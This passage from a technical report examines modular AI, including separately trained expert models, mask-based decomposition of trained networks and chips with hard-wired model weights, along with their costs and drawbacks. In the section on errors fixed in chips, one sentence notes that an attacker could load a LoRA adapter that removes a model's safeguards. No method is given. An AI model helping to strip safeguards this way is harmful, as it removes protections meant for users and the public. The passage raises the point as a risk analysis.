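The best FlexMoRE model has 10.75 billion weights and averaged 47.18 on six groups of tests. With the same experts at full size, the model has 33.27 billion weights and averaged 45.46. FlexOlmo's experts had lost general ability while they specialised, and compressing them may have removed some of that damage. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because Pirchert and colleagues chose each expert's rank using one of the six groups they later scored the model on. They also made the small experts from full-size ones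 that Ai2 had already trained, so their results show a saving in memory but not in training compute.

Another limitation is that someone has to choose FlexOlmo's domains in advance. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) address this in *EMO* by training a mixture of experts as one model and letting the domains form on their own. They assume that the tokens in a document usually belong to the same domain, so they restrict each document to a limited pool of experts.

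Suppose there are three experts, each token uses one, and the pool has room for two. The router gives a document's three tokens these probabilities:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Second token | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Third token | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The pool contains experts 1 and 3, which have the highest averages. In an ordinary mixture of experts, the third token would go to expert 2, but here it has to use expert 3. Over many documents, this restriction encourages groups of experts to specialise in subjects such as health or politics. In the ordinary model that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison, experts specialised in types of words such as prepositions and definite articles.

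EMO was trained on a trillion tokens and has 14 billion weights in 128 experts, with about 1 billion weights active for each token. Keeping only the 32 experts most relevant to a subject lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and keeping 16 lowered it by about 3. The same cuts lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by about 10 and 15 points. A handful of examples was enough to find the relevant experts. With all its experts, EMO scored slightly lower than the ordinary model on four of five groups of tests, by 0.8 to 1.9 points, and 0.4 points higher on the other.

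EMO trains its experts together in a single model designed to be split into parts, so it isn't an example of building a model from separately trained parts. It also differs from networks in which researchers look for modules after ordinary training. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues removed 32 experts, fine-tuned them and put them back. The full model improved, but less than the 32 experts had on their own.

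### When should separate training win?

Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, compare retraining with a system that averages the predictions of frozen experts. A trained gate sets the weights of the average for each text, so the system resembles Branch-Train-Merge more than it does BAR. They measure error by the divergence D(p‖π), which is zero when a model π gives every text its true probability p and grows as the two differ. If domain k makes up a share λ_k of the data, every model satisfies

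Σ λ_k D(p_k‖π) = D(p_mix‖π) + J

The left side is the average error on the separate domains. The right side contains the error on the mixture of domains and J, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the domains differ. For two equally common domains that share no texts, J is ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that fits the mixture perfectly still has an average error of 0.69 on the separate domains, because it gives each text half the probability that a specialist would.

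Cortes and colleagues prove that when the domains are balanced and very different, a gated system's error on the mixture can be as low as its worst expert's error. They conclude that the gated system then outperforms retraining whenever the worst expert's error is smaller than J.

However, this conclusion compares two different errors, the retrained model's average error on the separate domains and the gated system's error on the mixture. The equation holds for every model, so the gated system's average error on the separate domains also includes J. The penalty is small in any case, because these are errors on whole texts. In the example, 0.69 is the added error from not knowing at the start which domain a text belongs to, which is negligible over a document of a thousand tokens.

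A better argument for separate experts is that a real network has limited capacity, and conflicting training data pulls its weights in opposite directions. Cortes and colleagues tested this with two artificial domains, one of increasing numbers and one of decreasing numbers. The gated system outperformed models retrained on an even mixture, whatever mixture the test used. It even outperformed larger models retrained on the exact test mixture, as long as both domains were well represented. When nearly all the test data came from one domain, the models retrained on that mixture did better.

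The gated system had a loss of 4.99 per token on real text from Wikipedia, computer code and educational web pages, compared with 5.13 for a retrained model of similar size and 5.08 for a jointly trained mixture of experts. These systems had only about 20 million weights, so capacity was scarcer than it would be in a large model. Cortes and colleagues also prove that the two approaches give identical results for linear models, a simple class of model.

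Separate training should therefore do best when domains conflict, the network is small for the amount it has to learn, and nobody knows which domains users will need most. Retraining should do best when one mixture of domains is known in advance, and probably when learning one domain helps with another. In BAR's results, full retraining was well ahead on code, slightly behind on safety and about level on maths, so they don't show which case is more common in large models.

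### The largest tests so far

The published experiments with separately trained experts use base models of about 7 billion weights, and the largest combined model is FlexOlmo, with 37 billion. Shi and colleagues also tried a base model trained on 4 trillion tokens. With two added experts, it scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for Ai2's OLMo 2 7B, which used the same amount of training compute. The combined model took 2.5 times as much compute to run.

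FlexOlmo has at least one user outside Ai2, according to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026). Danish Foundation Models, the national project behind FlexMoRE, adopted it so that hospitals and public bodies could contribute to Danish language models without sharing their data. Neither that post nor any of the papers on FlexOlmo, BAR and FlexMoRE reports that a frontier developer has built a model this way. Leading companies publish few details of their training, so some may use similar methods privately. The experiments also don't show whether BAR's 1.4-point deficit against full retraining would grow or shrink with a much larger base model.

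## Can a network trained as a whole be cut into reusable parts?

FlexOlmo's experts are separate because its designers trained them separately. Most base models are trained end to end, so a developer who wants only the part that handles vision, for example, first has to find it. Researchers have found parts with recognisable functions in small networks, but have rarely shown that such a part works outside its original network.

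A part is sufficient for a task if the network can still do the task after researchers delete everything else. It is separate if deleting it ruins that task and leaves the others intact. It is reusable if it also works on inputs from a different source or inside another system.

Suppose a network has ten weights, and addition needs weights 1 to 6 while multiplication needs weights 4 to 10. Weights 1 to 6 are sufficient for addition, but they aren't separate, because deleting them also ruins multiplication. Sufficiency alone is weak evidence that a part is separate, since the whole network is sufficient for everything it does.

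### Finding subnetworks with masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for these parts by training masks. A mask assigns a 0 or a 1 to every weight in a finished network, and multiplying each weight by its mask value deletes some weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a subtask, such as addition, and freeze the network's weights. Give each weight a trainable score l, which sets the probability of keeping that weight at 1/(1 + e^(−l)). The probability starts at 0.9.
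2. Draw random masks from these probabilities, run the masked network on the subtask and adjust the scores to lower the loss. (A choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses a smooth approximation.)
3. Add a penalty that pushes all the scores down, so that a weight tends to survive only if the subtask needs it.
4. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

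The researchers avoided fractional mask values because these would rescale the weights, which could create a function the network had never learned. But choosing which weights to delete is still a form of training. Even 20 weights allow more than a million masks, and one of them might do the subtask by chance.

In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which one to perform. The masks for the two operations shared many weights in the input and output layers but fewer in between. The network had partly separated the operations, although its design did not require this.

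A second experiment tested reuse. The network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, with different inputs and outputs for each sum. An efficient network would learn addition once and use it for both. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask for a + b and then tested both the weights it kept and the weights it deleted. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where random guessing would score 1.

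| Weights in use | Feedforward network, a + b | Feedforward network, c + d | Recurrent network, a + b | Recurrent network, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those kept for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All the others | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |

The networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights, even though each set was sufficient and could have been reused. A recurrent network processes its input over several steps, so it could have used the same set for each sum in turn. The feedforward network received one pair of numbers at a time, so it could have shared weights too.

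The researchers suggest that routing is the obstacle. To add c and d with the weights it uses for a + b, the network would have to bring c and d to the same place as a and b, in the same form. But it can only move information through its weights, which usually also change the information.

They found a similar problem in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into a series of moves. These networks had trained on the full range of commands. A mask trained without combinations involving "jump" deleted weights that those combinations needed, even though the same rules applied to all the commands. This suggests that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations rather than one general rule for "twice".

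If base models are similar, a skill may exist in several copies, each tied to particular inputs and outputs. A developer who cut out one copy could get a module that adds numbers in a table but fails to add the same numbers when they appear in a sentence.

### A more favourable result

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, also used masks but reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained image networks to find the odd one out among four pictures. In three of the pictures, one shape was inside another and touching it, while the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the task by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by learning what the combination looks like as a whole.

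The researchers trained a mask for "inside" and tested the weights it kept on two kinds of puzzle. In the first kind, the odd picture had one shape touching the other from outside. In the second, one shape was inside the other but not touching it. If the network checks for "inside" and "touching" separately, the kept weights should do better on the first kind and the remaining weights on the second.

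The results mostly followed this pattern for images and for a similar grammar task. They were less clear for a network that had to check how many shapes there were and whether they touched. This network seemed to have a small, separate part for checking whether shapes touched, but its check on number was spread more widely.

Lepori and colleagues also ran the procedure on networks with random weights, which shows how much a mask can find by chance. Three sets of results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those of the random networks.

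The two studies' results are mostly compatible because they asked different questions. Lepori and colleagues asked whether a network separates two different operations. This is closer to Csordás and colleagues' test with addition and multiplication, which also found some separation. Csordás and colleagues' negative result came from testing whether a network uses the same weights when it needs the same operation twice. Lepori and colleagues didn't test that, or move a part into another network. They also had to decide which operations to look for, so their method can't list the parts of a base model whose internal operations nobody knows.

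### One module per class

In 2020, the software engineers Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan took a more practical approach and began dividing trained classifiers into smaller modules, to give neural networks some of the benefits of modular software. In one version, each module recognises a single class, such as the digit 3, and the system chooses the class whose module gives the highest score. In principle, a developer could then replace a faulty module, or reuse a working one in another classifier, without retraining the rest.

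Scores from different classifiers may not be comparable. If the borrowed module that recognizes 3s gives scores around 10 and the others give scores around 1, the system will label everything as a 3.

Some evidence suggests that classifiers contain weights specific to single classes. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights that an image classifier needed only for aeroplanes, it began to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Its accuracy on other classes barely changed.

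Pan and Rajan later extended their approach to convolutional networks and, with other researchers, to recurrent ones. Lee, Seong and colleagues write in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) that this work shows, mainly on standard benchmarks, that developers can sometimes split a classifier by class without losing test accuracy. But the reassembled classifier can match the original's accuracy and still behave differently. If each is right on 90 per cent of images but they make different mistakes, they can disagree on up to 20 per cent.

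Lee and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test. It looks at the 20 per cent of inputs on which the original network was least certain, and a set of modules passes if it meets three conditions:

- The reassembled classifier disagrees with the original on at most 10 per cent of these inputs, after allowing for sampling error.
- No two modules have an overlap of more than 50 per cent.
- Each module leaves out at least 30 per cent of the original network.

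The original weights stayed frozen, and a mask was trained for each class to remove whole neurons or channels instead of single weights. The networks were small by current standards, with fewer than 30 million weights each.

| Network and task | Method | Disagreement (%) | Largest overlap (%) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, 14 classes of text | Trained masks | 5.2 | 36.3 | Yes |
| BERT-small, 4 classes of news | Trained masks | 21.3 | 39.5 | No |
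| BERT-small, 14 classes of text | Wanda, deleting single weights | 1.0 | 99.4 | No |

Wanda, a standard method for shrinking networks, preserved the original decisions almost perfectly, but only by producing 14 nearly identical modules.

Every method and setting that Lee and colleagues tried failed on two image classifiers. They conclude that this kind of cut works on language models but not readily on vision models. That conclusion seems too strong, since cutting also failed on one of the two language tasks.

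Even the successful case is weak evidence for reuse. The worst of its 14 modules gave the wrong answer about its own class on 51 per cent of the uncertain inputs. The reassembled classifier still passed because the other modules could compensate, but a developer who used that module elsewhere would not have them. Lee and colleagues leave tests of reuse to future work.

### Providing slots for modules

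A developer could instead design a network with slots for modules before training it, but training may not put a different skill in each slot. Suppose a network has two modules and a router, and half of its training examples are additions and half are multiplications. The loss can be zero whether one module adds and the other multiplies, or both modules learn both operations and the router chooses between them at random. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't favor the first arrangement, even though only that one contains a separate adder that a developer could take out and reuse.

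This may explain why modules in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) specialised less with a learned router than with a fixed assignment. In EMO, a mixture-of-experts model, the experts formed groups by subject, but this required an extra rule about which experts each document could use. The experts in an existing mixture-of-experts model are unlikely to match the skills a developer wants unless something in its training encouraged them to, even though the model may look easier to cut up than a dense one.

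### Training a network so that it can be cut

A penalty on weights can encourage specialisation without slots. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network of about 195,000 weights on five calculations: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The numbers were in binary, and the network output the last seven digits of each answer. The loss included a penalty proportional to the absolute value of each weight.

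A penalty on the absolute value of each weight pushes the weight towards zero with the same force however small it is, so weights that contribute little end up at or near zero. A penalty on the square of each weight pushes less as the weight shrinks, so many small weights remain. In the experiments, the absolute-value penalty produced smaller and more specialised parts.

The researchers found the part for each calculation by setting one weight at a time to zero and measuring how much the output changed. They kept the most important quarter of the weights in each layer, except any with almost no effect. With a strong penalty, the part for a(a + b) could contain as little as 1.1 per cent of the network's weights. The last hidden layer was the most specialised, while the first remained largely shared, so the natural place to cut such a network may be between a shared trunk and several heads.

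Shi, Ouyang and Qian connected the parts for addition, multiplication and squaring in two ways to calculate a(a + b) without retraining. If a is 3 and b is 5, the first arrangement adds them to get 8, then multiplies by 3 to get 24. The second calculates 3² = 9 and 3 × 5 = 15, then adds these to get 24. With the two strongest penalties shown, both arrangements were at least as accurate as the full network.

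This is genuine reuse, because the addition part worked on numbers that came from other parts. But the researchers did the routing themselves, rounding each intermediate result to binary digits and passing it on in the same format as the original inputs. Csordás and colleagues think this routing step is hard for networks to learn. All the parts also came from one network, which had already learned a(a + b) directly.

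The accuracy scores are based on individual digits rather than whole answers, and they are relative to the full network. The least accurate full network got 78 per cent of the digits right for a(a + b). If errors in different digits were independent, it would get all seven digits right about 18 per cent of the time.

The paper also reports that training five separate networks takes 4.78 times as much work as training one joint network and extracting its parts. It calculates this work by multiplying the number of weights by the numbers of examples and epochs, not by measuring computation or time, so the ratio mostly reflects that five networks have nearly five times as many weights as one. The comparison also leaves out the work of recombining the parts. The separate networks were more accurate, at 86.8 per cent against 76.4.

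The estimate for extraction is particularly low because it counts a batch of 64 altered networks as one. Testing every weight took 194.7 million evaluations. At 2 FLOP per weight per evaluation, that comes to about 7.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, compared with 7 × 10¹¹ for training the joint network and 3.4 × 10¹² for training the five separate networks. By this count, joint training with extraction took about 23 times as much computation as separate training.

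Extraction took only 13 seconds because the network is tiny. Testing weights one at a time would be impractical for a base model, since the computation grows with the square of the number of weights. The researchers also estimated each weight's importance from gradients, which takes much less computation and found similar parts.

The method is more useful for training future models than for cutting up existing ones, because most existing models were trained without such a penalty. Model developers would also have to know in advance which skills they wanted to separate, and a base model learns far more than five.

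### Modules that are not sets of neurons

A network may also keep two functions separate without giving them different neurons. Suppose task A depends on a number s, task B depends on a number t, and two neurons have activations s + t and s − t. Deleting either neuron harms both tasks. But half the sum of the activations is s and half their difference is t, so researchers can set s to zero without changing t. If s is 3 and t is 1, for example, they would change the activations from 4 and 2 to 1 and −1.

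Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for this kind of separation by sorting neurons into groups, by rotating the activations into new coordinates, and by applying a more general linear transformation that can also stretch the activations.

Researchers tested the effect of deleting each part in small recurrent networks. One task was to respond in the opposite direction to a signal, and the other was to judge which of two signals was stronger. In one type of network, no grouping of neurons by how strongly they took part in each task could separate the tasks, and the researchers' index of separation was 0.00. The index rose to 0.37 with rotation and 0.47 with the general transformation, so deleting one part then harmed mainly one task.

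Saha and colleagues checked what information each part of larger pretrained models contained. In Swin-Base, an image model, they separated the content of a picture from its artistic style. Searching for similar images by style found matches in style 16 times as often as searching by content. When they could only sort neurons into groups, the ratio was 1.1. They found a similar separation between grammar and meaning in language models. They didn't delete these parts and test the models' behaviour, so the results show that the information can be separated, but not that the models use it separately.

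These findings may help explain why the image classifiers failed Lee and colleagues' test. Masks that delete whole neurons can't isolate functions that share neurons, even if a change of coordinates would separate those functions.

However, changing coordinates wouldn't reduce the computation needed to reuse a base model. In the example with s and t, a developer who needs only s still has to run both neurons and everything before them. Likewise, calculating the numbers that describe content in the image model still requires all the earlier layers. Saha and colleagues' method could give a new head a smaller and more relevant input, but it doesn't provide a smaller visual module to put in another system.

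## What is gained and lost when a module's weights are fixed in a chip?

An ordinary chip keeps a module's weights in memory and fetches them whenever the module runs. If the weights will never change, a manufacturer can build them into the circuits instead, as Tiplady proposed for his standard components. The module can run much faster and use less energy, but its owner can't correct it later, and the chip loses most of its value once the model is no longer used.

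### Fetching weights

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight the model uses. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, can read 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, which is enough to read the whole model about 210 times. One user therefore gets at most about 210 tokens a second, and the arithmetic for those tokens uses well under 1 per cent of the chip's computing capacity.

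The usual remedy is batching, or processing many users' requests together. The chip can then read the weights once to produce 50 tokens for 50 users, although nobody's text arrives any faster. Companies such as Groq and Cerebras instead keep the weights in SRAM, a fast rewritable memory on the chip. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* that reading a weight from SRAM still typically takes several times as much energy as computing with it.

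Read-only memory (ROM), whose contents are permanently set at the factory, takes less space than SRAM, which can be rewritten. An SRAM cell commonly needs six transistors to hold a bit, while a ROM cell needs one. *ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts a ROM cell at about a third of the area of an SRAM cell in one modern manufacturing process. The smaller cells make it possible to fit a whole model on a chip, beside the circuits that do the arithmetic.

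Fixing the weights also simplifies the arithmetic. A general multiplier has to accept any two numbers, but if one of them is always 5, the circuit can use 5x = 4x + x. In binary, multiplying by 4 moves every digit two places to the left, which takes only wires, so the circuit needs just one adder. For x = 3, binary 11 becomes 1100, and adding 11 gives 1111, or 15. A weight of 4 needs no adder, and a weight of zero needs no circuit. Liu and colleagues calculate that a multiplier for one fixed 4-bit weight takes 42.5 transistors on average, about a sixth as many as a general one.

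The gain from not fetching weights is smaller for vision. At 14.5 trillion FLOP per image, the largest DINOv3 uses each of its weights in roughly a thousand multiplications. An H100 can read all the weights in about 4 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes about 15 even at the chip's peak rate. Removing the reading would barely speed this up. A hard-wired visual component, the first item on Tiplady's list, would have to gain most of its speed from simpler arithmetic. (A small battery-powered device with little fast memory might still save a good deal of energy.)

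### Taalas's HC1

The main working example is the HC1, a chip with Llama 3.1 8B built into it. Taalas, a company founded in Toronto in 2023, introduced it in February 2026. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* reports that the chip has 53 billion transistors and an area of 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that current equipment can print, and that each card draws about 200 watts. The chip holds the weights in ROM, and uses SRAM for LoRA adapters and the KV cache, which stores the model's activations from earlier tokens. Taalas keeps the circuit secret, but its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, told The Next Platform that a single transistor can store a 4-bit weight and do the associated multiplication.

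Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, reports that Taalas's chip generates 17,000 tokens a second for each user, which he describes as nearly ten times the best rival's speed. He also claims that the system costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power, and all these figures are the company's own measurements. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, found the public demonstration so fast that a video of it would have looked like a screenshot, but he didn't time it. Later coverage, including SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), still relied on the company's speed figure. The chip is certainly very fast, but nobody outside Taalas seems to have published a careful test.

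Part of the speed comes from rounding the weights heavily. The HC1 stores them in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, and Bajic acknowledges that this lowers quality compared with the same model on a GPU, but doesn't say by how much. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025) ran over 500,000 evaluations of quantised Llama 3.1 models and found one 8-bit format effectively lossless. They tested nothing below 4 bits, so their results don't show how much quality is lost at 3 bits. Taalas plans to use a standard 4-bit format in its second generation, HC2, which should reduce the loss.

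Taalas says it needs two months to turn a new set of weights into working cards. SiliconANGLE reports that this is possible because only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ from one model to the next. The two-month figure applies only if the rest of the design already exists. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, so the model was 19 months old when the first chip appeared.

HC2 should hold about 20 billion weights per chip. At that density, DeepSeek R1, an open model with 671 billion weights, would fill 34 chips, compared with 84 at HC1's density. Each chip would hold different weights, so each would need its own version of the two changed layers. Bajic said in February that a leading language model on HC2 would be ready for use in the winter, but later coverage shows no sign of a finished HC2.

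AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine the company's technology with its own Instinct GPUs, but gave no price or product date. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reports that AMD completed the purchase on 17 November. It cites AMD's quarterly filing for a price of about 2.9 billion dollars in cash and shares, of which up to about 1.4 billion depends on certain conditions. AMD evidently values the technology highly, but nearly half the price is conditional, and *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* notes that AMD hasn't said which of its products will use it.

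### Fixed weights with a small trainable part

Researchers had already combined a fixed network with a small rewritable one. YOLoC, a 2022 design for detecting objects in images, stores the main network in ROM and adds a small side branch in SRAM that developers can train for a new set of objects. The older FixyNN fixes the early layers of a vision network and leaves the later ones programmable.

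ROMA applies this division to language models. It stores the base model in 1.86 gigabytes of ROM, and the LoRA adapters and KV cache in 288 megabytes of SRAM. The ROM can store either Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits per weight or Llama 3 8B at 2 bits. Four stored bits can form only 16 patterns, so to save space, a small circuit produces the outputs for all 16 once, and wires connect each place in the memory to the output it needs. This takes about a quarter as many transistors as ordinary ROM.

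In theory, ROMA writes up to 31,800 tokens a second with the smaller model while drawing 33 watts. Raising the adapters' rank from 16 to 64 lengthened input processing by less than 5 per cent. Longer text slows the chip much more. With 256 tokens of input, ROMA averages 20,078 tokens a second over a long answer, but with 2,000 tokens of input it averages only 8,533, because the chip has to keep reading a growing KV cache. Fixing the weights does not reduce that work. Wang and colleagues measure speed, area and power but not how well the 2-bit model answers, so its text might be noticeably worse.

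Zhang, Li and colleagues (*BitROM*, 2025) propose a ROM design for models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Multiplying by such a weight means subtracting the input, skipping it or adding it. One transistor holds two of these weights. LoRA adapters again provide the flexibility. They say that earlier designs of this type would need over 1,000 square centimetres of silicon for a model of 7 billion weights. The HC1 holds slightly more weights in about 8 square centimetres.

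Three-valued weights make it harder to reuse an existing module. In *AI baked into silicon*, falkai points out that rounding a finished model's weights to three values severely damages it, while a model trained with such weights from the start can perform almost as well as an ordinary one. Developers would therefore have to train a module for the chip, and couldn't just hard-wire DINOv3 or Llama this way.

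### A model stored in wires

Liu and colleagues designed a much larger system, for GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. The main difficulty is the cost of the photomasks, the plates a factory uses to print each layer of a chip. A full set costs about 30 million dollars for the process they chose. Storing the weights as separate fixed multipliers would spread the model over more than 200 different chips, each needing its own set of masks, and the masks would cost about 6 billion dollars in total.

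Their solution depends on how few values a 4-bit weight can take. Suppose four inputs of 1, 3, 4 and 2 have the weights 5, 2, 5 and 2. The circuit can add the inputs that share a weight before it multiplies:

5 × (1 + 4) + 2 × (3 + 2) = 35

This takes two multiplications instead of four. With 16 possible values, a neuron with 2,880 inputs never needs more than 16 multiplications. The weights exist only as wires that connect each input to the right group. The designers put these wires in the upper layers of the chip, where printing is cheaper, and keep the layers below identical. The model fits on 16 chips that share most of their masks, which reduces the mask cost to about $65 million. Including all other costs, the first version would cost $184 million, and a later version with new weights would cost $44.3 million.

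| Design | Weights built in | Stage reached | Tokens per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B, 3 and 6 bits | Built, with a public demonstration | 17,000 for one user | About 200 W |
| ROMA | Llama 3.2 3B, 4 bits | Simulated from a circuit design | Up to 31,800 | 33 W |
| ROMA | Llama 3 8B, 2 bits | Simulated from a circuit design | Up to 24,100 | 33 W |
| Liu and colleagues' processor | GPT-oss 120B, 4 bits | Simulated from a chip layout | 249,960 for up to 216 users together | 6.9 kW |

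Liu and colleagues report that their processor is 5,555 times as fast as an H100. This figure is hard to take seriously because it depends on the H100 producing only 45 tokens a second. GPT-oss 120B uses about 5 billion of its weights for each token. Even at 16 bits per weight, an H100 could read those weights more than 300 times a second for a single user. Batching would multiply its output further, as it does for the new processor with its 216 users.

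The doubtful baseline also affects the cost comparison. Liu and colleagues compare a rack of eight of their systems with 10,000 H100s over three years and find that the rack produces 12.65 times as many tokens per dollar, or 8.57 times if the weights change every year. By the same calculation, the advantage disappears if each H100 averages about 570 tokens a second across all its users, or about 390 with yearly changes. A well-run GPU would probably exceed both. The energy saving looks more secure because the processor uses so little energy, but the true ratio must still be far below the paper's 1,047.

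In this design, the hard-wired array that holds the weights takes up 69 per cent of each chip's area but uses only 25 per cent of its power. Most of the remaining power goes to the KV cache, attention and communication between chips.

### When the chip pays for itself

A hard-wired chip has a high fixed cost and a low cost per token, so it pays only in large volumes. Write F for the cost of the design and masks, s for the saving per token compared with running the same model on ordinary chips (after counting the cost of making each chip), and T for the number of tokens served before the model goes out of use. The chip is worthwhile if

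sT > F

Liu and colleagues estimate an upfront cost of 38 million dollars for an 8-billion-weight model. If the chip saves 5 cents per million tokens, T must exceed 7.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens to recover this cost. A chip that produces 17,000 tokens a second continuously produces 5.4 × 10¹¹ in a year, so the buyer needs about 1,400 chips for one year or 470 for three. The table varies one assumption at a time.

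| Assumption | Chips needed to break even in one year |
|---|---|
| As above | 1,400 |
| New weights for an existing design cost 5 million dollars | 190 |
| The saving is 1 cent per million tokens | 7,100 |
| The chips are busy a quarter of the time | 5,700 |

The saving and the 5 million dollars are illustrations, since Taalas hasn't published what it charges to change the weights. But Paresh Kharya, its vice president of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as getting customised chips in reasonable volumes. Taalas had spent only 30 million dollars in total when it launched the HC1, which makes Liu and colleagues' 38 million look plausible or a little high.

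A company like OpenAI or Google could easily keep thousands of chips busy with one model, but a hospital or a small robotics company could not unless it shared the chips with others. The saving s also tends to shrink while the chips are in use, because ordinary hardware gets cheaper and a newer model may do the same job with fewer weights.

### First place and years of service

T depends on how long the model stays in use, and waiting for the chip shortens that time. A two-month wait takes up a third of a six-month service life, a sixth of a one-year life and about 6 per cent of a three-year life.

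falkai estimates that new frontier models appear about every six months, and argues that hard-wired chips therefore suit consumer products better than work at the frontier. A company that sells access to the most capable model would lose a large part of its lead while waiting for the chips, and would then own hardware that runs an older model. Most uses don't require the best model, though. Bajic concedes that Llama 3.1 8B was "clearly not on the leading edge" when Taalas built it into a chip, but it is good enough for many jobs, such as summarising an email.

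Estimates of a model's service life vary. Liu and colleagues assume that a commercial model lasts about three years, with new weights each year. Wang and colleagues expect base models to change only over years, because developers have already used nearly all the available training data and further training brings small improvements. They cite Apple as a company that pairs a quantised base model with adapters. But outside developers had to retrain their adapters for new versions of Apple's base model until Apple stopped supporting those adapters. If Apple had put the base model in ROM, each device would have kept its original model and old adapters would have kept working, but app developers would have had to support every generation of device still in use.

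A visual component might last longer than a language model, because edges and textures don't go out of date, while a language model lacks information about events after its training. Better vision models do keep appearing, and DINOv3 replaced DINOv2 as the obvious choice for many systems. But an older component can remain in service as long as it is accurate enough for its job. For example, a factory that checks the same product every day has little reason to replace it.

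### Errors that stay in the chip

Developers can fix a fault in ordinary weights by sending out new ones, but to fix a hard-wired module they have to replace the chip. falkai compares such chips to models whose weights anyone can download, because in both cases the maker can't see how people use them, withdraw access or push out a correction. Safety testing has to come before manufacture, and falkai adds that current testing methods are far from comprehensive.

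Whether hard-wired chips can be withdrawn depends largely on where they are. A company that runs them in its own data centre can switch them off and go back to GPUs, losing what it paid for them. Nobody can do that with a million chips in hearing aids or toys, particularly if the devices never connect to a network.

Rewritable adapters are a partial remedy. The owner of an HC1 could load a LoRA that makes the model refuse a kind of request it used to answer, but the faulty weights would remain underneath. The rewritable memory that holds the adapter also lets an attacker load one that removes safeguards. falkai considers this harder than fine-tuning a downloaded model but possible for someone with resources, and expects a working method to spread. A chip with no rewritable part would resist such tampering but could not be repaired.

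One advantage of chips over downloaded weights is that people can't copy them for free. Someone who wants to misuse a thousand copies of a model needs a thousand chips.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker describes how a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. One of her examples is neural networks, whose main principles were decades old by the time GPUs, developed for video games, made large networks practical to train.

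GPUs suit any design that reduces to multiplying large matrices, while a hard-wired chip is built for one set of weights and is cheaper to replace if the new model resembles the old one. In Liu and colleagues' system, the cheaper update is possible only if the new model has the same dimensions as the old. A developer who keeps the shape of GPT-oss 120B pays 44.3 million dollars for new chips, while one who changes it pays roughly the original 184 million. The saving of about 140 million dollars is a reason to keep the old architecture even if another would be better. Liu and colleagues hope to remove the restriction on dimensions in future work. Taalas says it can turn any model into a chip, but its density figures suggest that its chips still best suit small models with few bits per weight.

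This pressure could help Tiplady's plan, which relies on a self-reinforcing early lead. It could also lock in a poor choice. If manufacturers had hard-wired the best vision model of 2020 into millions of robots, developers would have built heads, adapters and test procedures around its features, making it harder to switch to a model with better features.

### Would cheap standard chips lock developers in?

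Tiplady thought only a developer with enormous computing power or a chip factory could refuse the standard parts. The figures above suggest that a developer could do so with far fewer resources.

A developer doesn't need to own a factory to produce a hard-wired model. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for many others, manufactured the HC1. Liu and colleagues estimate that the upfront cost of a hard-wired model ranges from $38 million for 8 billion weights to $462 million for a trillion. If Kharya is right that training costs about 100 times as much as the chips, anyone who can afford to train a rival to the standard component can also afford to have that rival made as a chip.

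A company that refused the standard part could still run a different model on GPUs, which will remain on sale. AMD intends to sell Taalas's technology alongside its own. Taalas estimates that GPUs use roughly ten times as much power and that the hardware costs roughly twenty times as much. A company with a clearly better model might well accept the extra cost. Fewer would if the thousandfold savings in Liu and colleagues' paper were real, so the strength of the lock-in depends heavily on numbers that nobody has independently checked.

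Small developers are in a weaker position. A company that needs 50 chips can't spread 38 million dollars over them, so it would have to choose between chips with somebody else's weights and slower, more expensive GPUs. If a hundred such companies shared a component, each would pay 380,000 dollars of the fixed cost. Tiplady's mechanism works about as he described it in this case, since the cheapest part attracts the most users and gets cheaper as a result. But it would mostly constrain the developers with the least money to train something dangerous from scratch. The large AI companies, whose systems worry safety researchers most, could afford to have their own chips made.

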